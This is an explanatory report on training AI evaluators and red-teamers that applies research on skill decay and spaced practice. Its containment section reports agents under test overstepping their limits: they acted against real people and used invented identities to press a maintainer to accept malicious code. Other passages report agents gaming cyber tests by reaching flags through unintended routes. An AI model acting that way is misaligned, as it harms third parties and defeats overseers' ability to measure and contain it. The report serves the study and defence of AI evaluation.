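# Training AI evaluators and red-teamers: what learning science says about bootcamps and part-time programmes

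## The work of testing AI models and the need for people to do it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Evaluators design, run and analyse these tests and report the results. Red-teamers do less structured work, trying to make a model fail or misbehave. Governments want more of both because they want to know, before a powerful model is released, whether it could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and they would rather not rely on the developer's word.

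Training programmes have emerged to supply these people. Intensive bootcamps train people full-time for several days to several weeks, while part-time programmes spread the teaching over weeks or months, alongside a job or a degree. Which format produces more lasting skills is a question more about learning than about AI, and psychologists have studied parts of it for over a century. Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of the two formats on AI evaluators, so most of the evidence comes from other fields. How well it applies depends on what evaluators do and how soon after training they get to do it.

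### Who tests models for governments

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as the largest team in the world working on the risks of advanced AI. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. AISI (2024) counted one AI researcher in its whole parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), in June 2023, and more than 30 technical researchers at the institute by the following May. By March 2026 the institute had over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's annual report, and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. A new government has since disbanded DSIT. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, was worried that the department's replacement would take twelve months to settle, or about three generations of frontier models.

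The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, as Garance Burke reported for the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired that director within days. The successor resigned after a few months, other staff have left, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research.

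Even so, the centre's workload may be about to grow. Cybersecurity Dive reports that after Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release, the centre took on new voluntary tests of companies' models, and the administration began to consider mandatory government review of every new model. A centre of this size would probably need many more evaluators to carry out such reviews.

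The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal power over the companies, which AISI lacks. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. AISI depends on goodwill and can lose access to models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI got its access back only after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, the paper that describes this episode, counts similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan. The smaller institutes do part of their work in joint exercises. In a July 2025 exercise, Singapore's institute led the tests for fraud and for leaks of sensitive information, across nine languages, and AISI led the cybersecurity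 tests.

Pay is the obvious obstacle to hiring. In AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which closed in June 2026, most offers fell between £65,000 and £145,000, and the institute expected to fill the post at £85,000 to £95,000. That is already about double the base salary of £44,195, with a technical allowance making up the difference. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the private sector still pays more. It is also hiring, and they estimate that the UK's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for others, has 12,500 jobs.

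The same advert gives an idea of the standard a training course has to meet. AISI wanted applicants with a demonstrated track record of relevant work. Research scientists also needed hands-on research experience with language models, experience of writing research code and an ability to "poke holes in safety claims". Earlier training, for instance through the mentored research programme MATS, counted as a useful signal but was not required.

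The US government faces hiring obstacles that go well beyond pay. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), by the legal research organisation LawAI, examined how the federal government could bring in outside specialists at short notice during an AI-related crisis. It divided the specialists needed into eight groups, including one for model evaluation and red-teaming, and concluded from interviews that most of these specialists work in companies, universities and non-profits. Even the expedited hiring routes take three to six months. A Secret-level clearance typically takes several months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year. Only US citizens can get these clearances, which excludes a significant share of the AI experts in the country. People at AI companies often hold shares or options that clash with conflict-of-interest rules, and hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge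 to assess a specialist quickly.

Training cannot fix most of this, since more bootcamp graduates would not make security clearances any faster. But it can widen the pool of people worth hiring and maintain their skills while they wait. Maintaining skills matters most for one of LawAI's six recommendations, a national reserve corps of vetted experts who would hold regular joint exercises and whom the government could call up in a crisis. A reservist might go a year without working on a government evaluation and then need the skill within days.

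### One evaluation from start to finish

A government might want an evaluator to find out whether an AI agent, meaning a model that uses software tools and works through many steps on its own, could break into a company's network. The skills evaluators need can be sorted into three kinds. Knowledge is what a person can state, such as what a confidence interval is. Procedure is a sequence of steps a person can carry out, such as launching a test on an isolated machine. Judgement is choosing well when no rule gives the answer, such as deciding whether a model solved a task or found a way round it.

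Evaluators start by defining the threat: who might use the agent, against what, and which of its abilities would make the difference. AISI calls this risk modelling, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) argues that nobody can turn test results into an assessment of risk without it. AISI's long-term aim is to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. Risk modelling requires knowledge of the relevant field, in this case network security and how attackers behave, and some of that knowledge is secret. Evaluators also need judgement to choose which threats deserve their time.

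Evaluators next design the tasks. Because they cannot test an agent by having it attack a real company, they use what *Declare and Justify* (2024) calls proxy tasks to estimate how well the system could exploit the threat. In cybersecurity, these are usually "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must find a piece of data hidden in a target computer system. They are easy to score because the agent either finds the data or does not. Tasks that call for written answers need a rubric, a list of what a right answer must contain, precise enough for another model to grade with. People can practise writing tasks and rubrics as a procedure, but deciding whether a proxy resembles the threat takes judgement. If the threat is an unskilled beginner, for example, the prompts should look like a beginner's. The judgement is difficult because, as AISI found, a model's performance can vary greatly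 from one area of cybersecurity to another, so a low score in one area is poor evidence about the rest.

Evaluators then build a sandbox for the agent to work in, which is a computing environment closed off from everything the agent should not touch. Setting one up is procedural work that involves fairly heavy engineering, but deciding what the agent may access from inside it takes judgement.

A first attempt usually understates what a model can do, so evaluators work to get its best performance, which the field calls elicitation. They reword the instructions, adjust settings, give the model extra training on similar problems, switch off the developer's safety filters where they have permission, or build software around the model that lets it use tools and check its own work. Each technique is a procedure, but deciding when to stop takes judgement. That decision matters considerably because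 AISI showed in 2026 that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability. Evaluators will also overestimate a model if they tune it on the same tasks they later score it on, so AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing.

Running the test is the most procedural step, and shared tools have made it more so. AISI released its toolkit, Inspect, as open-source software in May 2024. Evaluators can use Inspect to set up repeatable multi-step tests, score them, compare models and keep detailed logs, and a companion collection holds over 200 ready-made evaluations. AISI reported that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its in-house framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. The non-profit evaluator METR has built its platform on Inspect. In June 2026 AISI added the Engineering Playbook, a free guide to the rest of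 the infrastructure. Its five layers are Evaluate (the testing framework), Isolate (sandboxes), Connect (links to model providers and cost control), Run (the researcher's working platform) and Scale (hosting very large models). Trainees who practise on Inspect learn a tool that many employers use, but a course can teach Inspect well and still do little to develop the judgement needed in the other steps.

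How long the run takes depends on its depth. AISI's 2024 plan had three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they turn up something worrying, evaluators spend another one to two weeks on manual work. The deepest tier can take several weeks and may include experiments that compare people using the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine.

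AISI uses red-teaming at the upper tiers, where subject experts probe the model by hand. They sometimes work through the defined steps of a scenario and sometimes start from a broad goal to see how far the model gets. Experts can notice things that nobody thought to write a test for, but they cover less ground because they usually try each scenario only once. Red-teamers therefore rely on deep knowledge of a subject and judgement about what to try next, with comparatively little fixed procedure.

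After the run, somebody has to read the transcripts, which record everything the agent did. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that gets the flag by an unintended route receives a full score, even though it has shown something different from what the task was meant to measure. If an agent fails because a tool crashed, its score of zero is not evidence of what it can do. AISI has published two tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, that help people decide which parts of a long transcript to examine, and AI systems now do some of the first reading. Deciding what happened is still a matter of judgement, probably more so than any other part of the process.

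The statistics come next, and they again depend more on knowledge and procedure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers 60% of cybersecurity questions correctly. Suppose the test had 50 questions, drawn at random from a large stock. The standard error, the usual measure of how much the result would vary by chance, is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50, or about 0.07. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 46% to 74%. With 500 questions, it would run from about 56% to 64%. An evaluator who tests two models on 50 questions each and concludes that the one scoring 65% is better than the one scoring 60% has made an elementary mistake, though one that is easy to make near the end of a two-week test.

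Evaluators finish by writing a report. If the agent broke into the test network, they can conclude that it is able to do at least that much. A failure is weaker evidence, because the agent might have succeeded with better elicitation, so *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* treats demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound. Evaluators also need to compare the results with those of earlier models, or of human experts or novices on the same tasks. They then have to explain the findings to a minister or an official who wants to know whether the model is safe. AISI's view in 2024 was that the science was too young to certify any system as safe. Evaluators need judgement and writing skill to make that limit clear while still giving the reader a useful result.

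### Containment and the incident of summer 2026

On 4 August 2026 (the date given by Cyber Daily), AISI announced that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine cyber evaluation that compared an older simulated network with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. Both settings were common because evaluators wanted to see the most a model could do.

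In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the test, taking 19 separate actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and the institute stopped every run within about an hour. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but AISI admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

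Both OpenAI actions came from a single run, which leaves nine of the 43 Mythos runs, or about one in five. It would be wrong to apply that rate to other settings, because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

Few of the causes were procedural. The agents caused trouble through the open internet access AISI had given them, without breaking out of the sandbox or attacking AISI's own systems. AISI had accepted that access as a reasonable risk with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that earlier models needed that instruction. AISI also had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran, so general security monitoring detected the traffic only afterwards.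 Some of the task instructions contained errors that led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that no legitimate solution existed. Correcting these task design errors would not have been enough, since agents misbehaved in some runs even with correct instructions.

So an engineer could have followed every step for building a sandbox and still have produced this incident. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time, is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its cyber tests, and checks that tasks are solvable by the intended route. Its principle is that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Containment therefore belongs in the core of a syllabus rather than in the engineering module, because anyone who designs tasks or sets an agent's permissions makes containment decisions. The incident also suggests that trainees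 need practice in making those decisions on varied cases and in reopening old ones, since a trainee who followed the standard practice for cyber testing of a year earlier would have left the internet connection on.

### Five terms from research on learning

Psychologists who study training use a few specialised terms, and the arguments for and against bootcamps are hard to follow without them.

*Massed practice* packs all the practice of some material into one session or a few adjoining ones. *Spacing* spreads the same total practice time over sessions separated by gaps. Reading transcripts for eight hours on one Monday is massed practice, while reading them for two hours on each of four Mondays is spaced. Both terms describe the schedule for particular material, not the length of the course. A ten-week evening course that covers statistics only in week three gives massed practice in statistics,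 whereas a three-week bootcamp can return to the subject every other morning.

The *retention interval* is the time between the last practice and the test or real use of a skill. If a course ends on 1 March and a graduate first builds a sandbox at work on 1 June, the interval is three months. A quiz on the last afternoon of the course has an interval close to zero, so a good mark on it is weak evidence that the graduate will be able to build the sandbox in June.

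*Transfer* means applying what one has learned to a problem that differs from those practised. For example, someone who has learned to spot cheating in transcripts of hacking tasks shows transfer when they spot it in a transcript of a chemistry task. Evaluators need to do this often, because new models and threats will rarely match the exercises.

An *effect size*, written as *d* or *g*, is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely individual scores vary. Suppose one group of trainees averages 70 points on a test and another averages 64, with a standard deviation of 12 in both groups. The difference is 6 points, so *d* = 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the first group scored higher than the average member of the second. Effect sizes let researchers compare a study that counted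 points with one that counted errors or minutes, but they do not show whether a six-point difference on that test matters to anybody's work.

### New recruits and serving officials

Governments can get evaluators by hiring new people or retraining current staff, and the same training format won't necessarily suit both groups.

New recruits typically know programming and machine learning, and have most to learn about threats, containment and what a government needs from a report. They are often free to study full-time, which favours a bootcamp, but the wait between training and work is a problem. If American hiring takes three to six months even by the quick routes, and a clearance can take longer, someone who trains before applying faces a retention interval of about half a year before working on a real evaluation. AISI's selection process has up to six stages, with security checks before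 appointment. Running the bootcamp after recruits start the job would remove the wait, but the government would then have to choose people before seeing how well they respond to the training.

A serving official's strengths and gaps are nearly the opposite of a young engineer's. An analyst from a security department may already hold a clearance and know a good deal about how attackers behave. The first step of an evaluation requires that knowledge, and young engineers usually lack it. Programming and statistics are harder for officials, and a complete beginner needs more than a few weeks to learn them. A part-time programme fits around an official's job. It also lets officials whose jobs involve evaluation apply what they learn within days, but many will not have such jobs. LawAI recommends training existing staff partly so that agencies can recognise and hire good specialists. Officials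 in that role need to read evaluations critically but may never run one. A useful course for them would spend little time on Inspect and a great deal on proxies, lower bounds and small samples.

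## How fast trained skill fades and goes out of date

Someone who finishes a bootcamp and then waits six months for a security clearance will start work with less skill than they had when the course ended. Psychologists call this loss skill decay and have studied it since the early 1900s, mostly with tasks that have little in common with AI evaluation. Their best recent estimate is that people lose about half the accuracy they gained from training after six months without using the skill. The models and tools will also have changed by then, so some of what the recruit still remembers will be wrong.

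### Measuring what is left

Researchers measure skill decay by testing people at the end of training and again after a period away from the task. They report the drop in average score as an effect size.

The second test can understate forgetting because people begin relearning as soon as it starts. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, gives the example of a golfer who misses the first putt by more than two feet and then lands all the others within six inches of the hole. A researcher who averages the putts will conclude that the golfer forgot almost nothing. Tatel used only the first trial, or the first block of trials, wherever the original studies reported it. Many of them reported only a single overall score, so the losses reported in this literature are probably too small. Ackerman and Tatel (2024), in *Resolving problems with the skill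 retention literature*, demonstrated the problem with data from 150 people on four tasks, including two air traffic control simulations. How much skill people seemed to have lost after a one-month break depended on how the researchers measured and analysed it.

People can also trade speed for accuracy. An evaluator who comes back nervous about making mistakes might check everything twice, so a researcher who counted only errors would miss the decay.

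The first attempt after a break matters more for some tasks than for others. If an evaluator is slow to write a rubric, the institute loses an hour, but if they give an agent the wrong network permissions, it may act against real people before they have had a chance to relearn the skill.

### Half the gain in about six months

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025), the largest review of the subject so far, combined 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. For each month a skill went unused, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

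The fitted line for accuracy starts with a loss of 0.25 standard deviations, probably because people forget quickly in the first days and a straight line can't show that. Adding 0.08 a month for 6.5 months brings the loss to 0.77. This is about half the average gain from training, which was 1.49 in Tatel's thesis, an earlier version of the analysis on nearly the same data. The same calculation works for speed, where the line starts with a loss of 0.14 and the average gain was 1.89. Leaving out the starting loss for accuracy gives a loss of 0.52, which would wrongly suggest that training had raised accuracy by only about 1.04.

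Tatel used the fitted lines to estimate how much of the original gain people keep:

| Months without use | Accuracy gain left | Speed gain left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 83% |
| 6 | 52% | 72% |
| 9 | 36% | 62% |
| 12 | 20% | 52% |
| 15 | 5% | 42% |

The loss in accuracy reaches one standard deviation between 9 and 12 months after the course. A trainee who was average at the end of the course would by then perform at the 16th percentile of the newly trained group.

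The bottom rows are less reliable than the top ones. The accuracy line predicts that people lose their whole gain by about 15.5 months. At two years it predicts a loss of 2.12, which would leave a graduate worse at building a sandbox than before training. Little data supports the line at that distance, since 218 of the 493 breaks in Tatel's main dataset lasted less than a week and only 14 lasted more than a year. Curved lines fitted the accuracy data better, but they implied that people regain skill by waiting, so Tatel kept the straight one. Real losses over two years can still be severe. Tatel cites a study by de Ruijter and colleagues in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after earning the certificate.

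The average also hides wide variation. The length of the break explained only about 14% of the differences between studies in how much accuracy people lost. The monthly loss was 0.09 smaller in unpublished studies than in published ones, a gap as large as the overall rate. On the other hand, in 378 of the 1,352 comparisons people did better after the break than before it, often because the break was so short that the second test amounted to more practice. Those cases pull the average loss down. The estimate is good enough to show that graduates need checking after three to six months, but it can't predict how much any one graduate will have kept.

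### Evaluation is mostly mental work

A more basic problem with applying the 2025 review to evaluators is that it covers only skills with a motor component, such as resuscitation, surgery, flying, shooting and golf. Tatel left out anything that people could demonstrate by reciting the steps or answering multiple-choice questions. Evaluators type, but their typing skill doesn't affect how well they read transcripts.

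In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) gathered 189 results from 53 articles. Averaged over breaks of all lengths, people lost more skill on cognitive tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than on physical ones (0.75). They also lost about three times as much on measures of accuracy (1.00) as on measures of speed (0.32). Both comparisons are bad news for evaluators, whose work is cognitive and needs to be accurate.

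The cognitive figure may be too pessimistic an estimate for evaluators. About three-quarters of the cognitive results came from artificial tasks, some of which involved memorising nonsense syllables, compared with two-fifths of the physical results. Arthur and colleagues found that artificiality made almost no difference, but Tatel, with far more data, found that accuracy faded by about 0.16 a month on laboratory tasks and only 0.05 on real-world ones. People also kept complex skills better than simple ones, and an evaluation is both a real-world task and a complex one. Arthur and colleagues also excluded studies in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the break, which helps more with cognitive tasks than with physical ones. An unemployed graduate who reads about evaluations and argues over them with friends is doing some mental rehearsal.

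The 1998 data are also sparse and inconsistent. People tested after one to three months had lost 0.65 on average, less than the 1.01 lost by people tested within a week. Waiting doesn't restore skill, so the studies must have used very different tasks. Only three results came from breaks of more than a year.

Nobody seems to have measured how fast evaluators in particular lose their skills. A course organiser could reasonably assume that a graduate who hasn't worked on an evaluation for six months has lost a substantial part of what they learned, but the evidence doesn't support a specific figure.

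### What slows the loss

The simplest protection against skill fade is to learn more during the course. Suppose an evaluator needs to score 60 out of 100 to work safely, and that everyone loses two points a month. A trainee who leaves the course with 70 points will fall below the standard after five months, while one who leaves with 90 will take fifteen. A similar effect may explain why more able trainees seem to forget less. Arthur and colleagues report the common argument that these trainees learn more in the same amount of time.

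Courses often stop too early for this to help. Many of the experiments ended training after one error-free attempt, but Arthur and colleagues point out that people keep learning long after they stop making errors. A trainee who has launched one test successfully, with an instructor at the next desk, has got little further than that first error-free attempt.

*The Effect of Overlearning on Long-Term Retention* (Rohrer, Taylor and colleagues, 2005) defines overlearning as further study in the same session after one perfect trial. A trainee who needs ten attempts to get a procedure right and then does five more has done 50% overlearning. The evidence for it is mixed. Tatel cites a 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues that found a moderate benefit (*d* = 0.63). Arthur and colleagues found only a weak one, though just 30 of their results included any information on overlearning. Rohrer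 and colleagues described the long-term effect as unclear.

Tatel suspects that the main protection against losing a skill is practising it until it becomes automatic, which most people never manage during training. Soldiers manage it with weapon assembly because the army makes them repeat it so many times. Evaluators have a few routines similar enough to be worth drilling, such as cutting off an agent's network access or stopping every run at once. Drilling is a poor way to teach transcript reading because each transcript is different. It also takes time that a course could spend revisiting the material on another day.

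Tatel found that accuracy faded more slowly when people had some chance to use the skill during the break, even if only in an earlier test, but found no such benefit for speed. This was a comparison between studies rather than an experiment, so the people who got those chances may have differed in other ways, and many researchers never recorded whether their participants had practised. Still, the finding is plausible and acting on it takes little effort. A reservist who helps with a small evaluation every few months should retain more skill than one who only keeps a certificate, although how often refreshers are needed is a separate question.

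People may also lose less skill when they are tested in conditions like those they trained in. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.94 when the later test used the same setting and procedure as the training, and 2.07 when either had changed. Only four results involved a change, so the size of that gap is unreliable, but the finding still gives courses a reason to train people on the software their future employers use.

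### Why relearning is quicker

Some of the earliest researchers in this field experimented on themselves. Tatel recounts how one of them, Swift, practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and retrained over 11 days. Another learned to type over five months of daily practice and tested himself again 25 years later, and once more 50 years later, when he was over 80. In these early studies, people did worse at first than they had at the end of training, but they recovered the skill in less time than they had taken to learn it.

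Psychologists call the time saved when relearning a skill "savings". If an evaluator needs 20 hours to learn to build a sandbox and, a year later, 5 hours to get back to the same standard, the saving is 15 hours, or 75%. Savings exist because people can be unable to do something on demand without having lost it completely. One long-standing explanation of forgetting is that later learning makes a memory harder to retrieve without erasing it, and that the first few attempts supply cues that bring it back. People also tend to remember the outline of a task after forgetting the details. The evaluator still knows what a sandbox is for and roughly what goes into it, and only needs to relearn the commands.

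So a graduate who has lost half of their gain might recover most of that loss with a few days of practice, without repeating half of the course, provided they practise before the live evaluation. This makes a reserve corps look more realistic than the decay figures alone would suggest, although a government that needs results within days of calling people up would still have to choose those who have practised recently.

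### Skills that go out of date

Skills can go out of date without being forgotten. Someone who remembers a 2024 course perfectly may still do the wrong thing in 2026 because the work has changed. Before the incident of summer 2026, AISI's staff still knew how to contain a model, but they had formed their judgement about internet access when models were weaker. More rehearsal wouldn't have helped, and might have made the outdated habit harder to notice.

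ARENA, a five-week AI safety bootcamp in London, wrote after its summer 2026 course that state-of-the-art techniques in the field "can become obsolete within a matter of months". This is the organisers' impression, not a measurement, but if they are right, course content can go out of date about as fast as people forget it. They acted on this impression for that course by adding a chapter on alignment science, new methods for examining the inside of a model, and material on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it tried to cause harm. Participants still asked for more on red-teaming and on working with coding agents. One wondered whether the course should spend less time on the inner workings of models, given how the industry's priorities had shifted.

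Some parts of the training go out of date much faster than others. ARENA's week on evaluations covered threat modelling, connecting to models through their developers' interfaces, using models to write test questions, AISI's Inspect toolkit, and building agents. Knowledge about a particular model, such as which instructions get the best performance out of it or how it tends to cheat, probably goes out of date fastest. Code that connects to a developer's interface can stop working when the interface changes. Inspect has already lasted more than two years, but it will change too.

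Experimental design and statistics hardly go out of date. The formula for the standard error is the same whichever model answers the questions, and evaluators will always need a baseline to compare a score with. Some ARENA participants asked for clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance.

Some parts of an evaluator's judgement last longer than others. The habit of asking whether an agent could reach real people from inside a test will stay useful for as long as anyone tests agents, but last year's conclusion that agents were too weak to do any harm that way is already out of date.

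Graduates are likely to forget some statistics, even though it doesn't go out of date, because it is a cognitive skill and many of them won't use it every week. But they will relearn the same material, so they get the full benefit of savings (relearning faster than they first learned). They benefit less when a tool has changed, and old habits may get in the way. A bootcamp whose graduates face a six-month wait would do better to spend most of its teaching time on design, statistics and judgement, and to teach only as much of the current tools as the exercises require. The employer can teach the rest in the first week of the job, using the version current by then.

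## Spreading practice over time

A course can make skills last longer, without adding teaching time, by spreading practice out. If trainees have two hours to learn how to calculate a confidence interval, they will usually remember more of it months later if they do one hour now and one in a few weeks than if they do both this afternoon. Psychologists call this the spacing effect and have studied it since the 1880s. The effect is well established, but it is less clear how much it helps with work as complex as evaluation, and most of the experiments compared schedules very different from those of a bootcamp and a part-time programme.

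### From first practice to final test

In a spacing experiment, people practise some material, wait, practise it again, wait again and take a test. The first wait is the gap and the second is the retention interval. Researchers vary the gap and try to keep everything else the same. For example, one group of trainees might do ten confidence-interval problems on 1 March and ten more straight afterwards, while another group does ten on 1 March and ten on 8 March. Each group takes the test four weeks after its own last problem, because if everyone took it on the same date, the spaced group would have the unfair advantage of more recent practice.

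Keeping the amount of practice equal is hard. In some well-known studies of foreign vocabulary, people practised in every session until they got everything right. People with longer gaps between sessions forgot more and so needed more practice each time, which may explain why they did better later. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) pointed out this flaw in *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks*, a review of 317 experiments on recall of words, facts and similar material.

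The review by Cepeda and colleagues provides strong evidence that spacing practice improves recall. Across 271 comparisons with equal study time, people recalled 47.3% of the material after spaced practice and 36.7% after massed practice. Only 12 of the comparisons showed no benefit or a loss. But in the review's analysis of longer and shorter gaps between practice sessions, 80% of the results came from tests within a day of practice and only 4% from tests more than a month later. The review therefore has little evidence on how gap length affects what evaluators remember if they spend more than a month waiting for a security clearance after a course.

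### Why a gap helps

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Their three main explanations would lead a course organiser to plan review sessions in somewhat different ways.

One explanation for the benefit of spacing is that the second session makes people recall the first. Recall strengthens memory, and successful recall strengthens it more when it is difficult. A trainee who repeats a calculation after ten minutes hardly has to think back, but after three weeks they have to work to remember what goes under the square root. If this explanation is right, longer gaps should help until people can no longer recall the first session, and then the benefit should shrink. A review session that doesn't require any recall should do little good. Cepeda and colleagues cite an experiment by Thios and D'Agostino in which the length of the gap mattered only when people had to retrieve what they had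 seen earlier.

Another explanation is that people store some of their surroundings and state of mind along with the material, which later act as cues. Sessions on different days supply different cues, so the situation at the test is more likely to resemble one of them. Cepeda and colleagues simulated this by letting the context drift at random over time. They found that the best gap between sessions was longer when the test was later, which fits the experimental results well. However, recall often doesn't improve when researchers deliberately make people learn the same thing in more varied ways, which is hard to square with this explanation.

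Spacing may also help because people give less attention to something they have just seen. If so, immediate repetition would waste time. There is some direct evidence for this explanation, including an eye-tracking study in which people gave more attention to spaced items. But the best gap between sessions depends heavily on how long people then wait for the test. If the gap affected only how well they attended to the second session, the same gap would be best whatever the wait. Lapses of attention also can't easily explain why a three-week gap should work better than a one-week gap.

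In a doctoral thesis, *Spacing and Task Complexity in Mathematics Learning*, Murray (2025) concludes that the recall explanation has the most support, possibly in combination with context. Part of the evidence is a comparison of three computer models of memory on data from 14 earlier experiments with 2,979 participants. The two models in line with the recall explanation predicted the results better than the one that combined context and attention. If this explanation is right, trainees should do the task again from memory in a review session, held before they have forgotten so much that they need to be taught from scratch.

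### How long the gap should be

The most useful experiment for setting a timetable is in *Spacing Effects in Learning* (Cepeda, Vul and colleagues, 2008). The researchers taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts online, such as which European country eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway). In the first session, people practised until they had answered every question correctly once. In the second, they went through the whole list twice and saw the right answer each time. People were randomly assigned to one of 26 combinations of the gap between sessions (up to 105 days) and the retention interval between the second session and the final test (up to 350 days).

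| Time from second session to test | Best gap for recall (estimated) | Gap as a share of that time | Gain in recall over no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 43% | 10% |
| 35 days | 8 days | 23% | 59% |
| 70 days | 12 days | 17% | 111% |
| 350 days | 27 days | 8% | 77% |

The best gap gets longer as the wait before the test increases, but much more slowly. When people have to remember the facts for 50 times as long, the best gap is only nine times as long. The estimates in the second column come from curves fitted to the results, and the gains in the last column are for the best gap the researchers actually tried. "No gap" meant a break of about three minutes.

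Cepeda and colleagues also fitted a formula to the results, which helps to explain why there is a best gap at all:

recall = A × (0.011*t* + 1)^(−R)

Here *t* is the number of days since the second session, A is the share of facts a person can recall immediately after it, and R is how fast they forget from then on. Both A and R depend on the gap, *g*, in days:

A = 0.76 + 0.24 × e^(−0.017*g*)

R = 1 + 0.092 × (ln(*g* + 1) − 3.453)²

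A longer gap between sessions lowers A, because people have forgotten more by the second session. Lengthening the gap also lowers R, up to about a month, so people forget what they do know more slowly. A short gap is better if the test is a few days away, because people have little time to forget, but if the test is a year away, slower forgetting matters more than how much they knew at the start.

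Suppose a member of a reserve corps learns the procedure for stopping every run of an evaluation at once, and may need it a year later. The nearest condition in the experiment is the 350-day one, which suggests a review about 27 days after the first practice. With *g* = 27, A is 0.91 and R is almost 1, so predicted recall at 350 days is 0.91 ÷ 4.85, or 19%. If the reservist reviews the procedure after only one day, 26 days too early, A rises to nearly 1 but R rises to 1.70, and predicted recall falls to 7%. If they review it 26 days too late, at 53 days, predicted recall is still 17%. The formula peaks at 23 days, and the best gap tested for this delay was 21 days. The reservist should therefore review the procedure three to four weeks after learning it, and an organiser who can't schedule the review then should choose a later date over an earlier one.

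Applying this to evaluators requires a good deal of caution. The facts in the experiment were single words, whereas a shutdown procedure is a sequence of actions. Many people dropped out of the longer conditions, leaving only 25 in the group with a 21-day gap and a 350-day wait, too few to read much into the difference between 21 days and 27. The most important limit may be that, even with the best gap, people who had once recalled every fact could be expected to remember only about a fifth of them a year later. One well-timed review is far better than a badly timed one, but it isn't enough for a procedure that has to work the first time.

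More reviews would help, though research offers little guidance on how to arrange them. In the studies that Cepeda and colleagues reviewed in 2006, people recalled 62.0% with the popular approach of making each gap longer than the last and 58.6% with equal gaps, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The same review includes an experiment that tested people 168 days, or about six months, after their second session, which is closer to the wait many American recruits face. In one part of the experiment, people recalled 33% of the material when the two sessions were one day apart, 47% when they were a week apart, 56% at 28 days and 43% at 84 days. A second session about a month after the first therefore looks like a reasonable default for anyone who will need the material in six to twelve months.

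### Whether it works for complex tasks

The main reason to doubt that any of this applies to evaluators comes from Donovan and Radosevich (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect*. They combined 112 effect sizes from 63 studies and found that spaced practice beat massed practice by 0.46 standard deviations on average. The benefit varied enormously with the task. They had students rate each task for complexity, mental demands and physical demands, and then sorted the tasks into four groups:

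| Type of task | Benefit of spacing (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Simple, mainly physical | 0.97 |
| Moderately complex, mainly mental | 0.42 |
| Highly complex, mainly physical | 0.11 |
| Highly complex, both mental and physical | 0.07 |

Of the three ratings, only complexity correlated reliably with the size of the benefit (−0.25), with more complex tasks tending to benefit less from spacing. Evaluation is highly complex, which suggests that spacing would help less in teaching it, but none of the four groups contains highly complex desk work. Evaluation falls somewhere between the second group, where the benefit was moderate, and the fourth, where it was close to zero.

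A better reason to doubt the result is that Donovan and Radosevich mostly measured the effect of short rests. They defined massed practice as continuous practice without rest, and in most of the spaced conditions whose timing they knew, the rests lasted ten minutes or less. The benefit was largest (0.71) with rests of under a minute and smallest (0.16) with gaps of more than a day, the reverse of what long-term memory research would suggest. Only 16 of the 112 effects came from tests held at least a day after practice, 13 of them exactly 24 hours after. The simple tasks probably benefited so much because people get tired and bored when they repeat a movement without stopping. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether an evaluator should return to transcript reading after three weeks. Cepeda and colleagues also found at least 55 articles that met the review's criteria but were missing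 from it.

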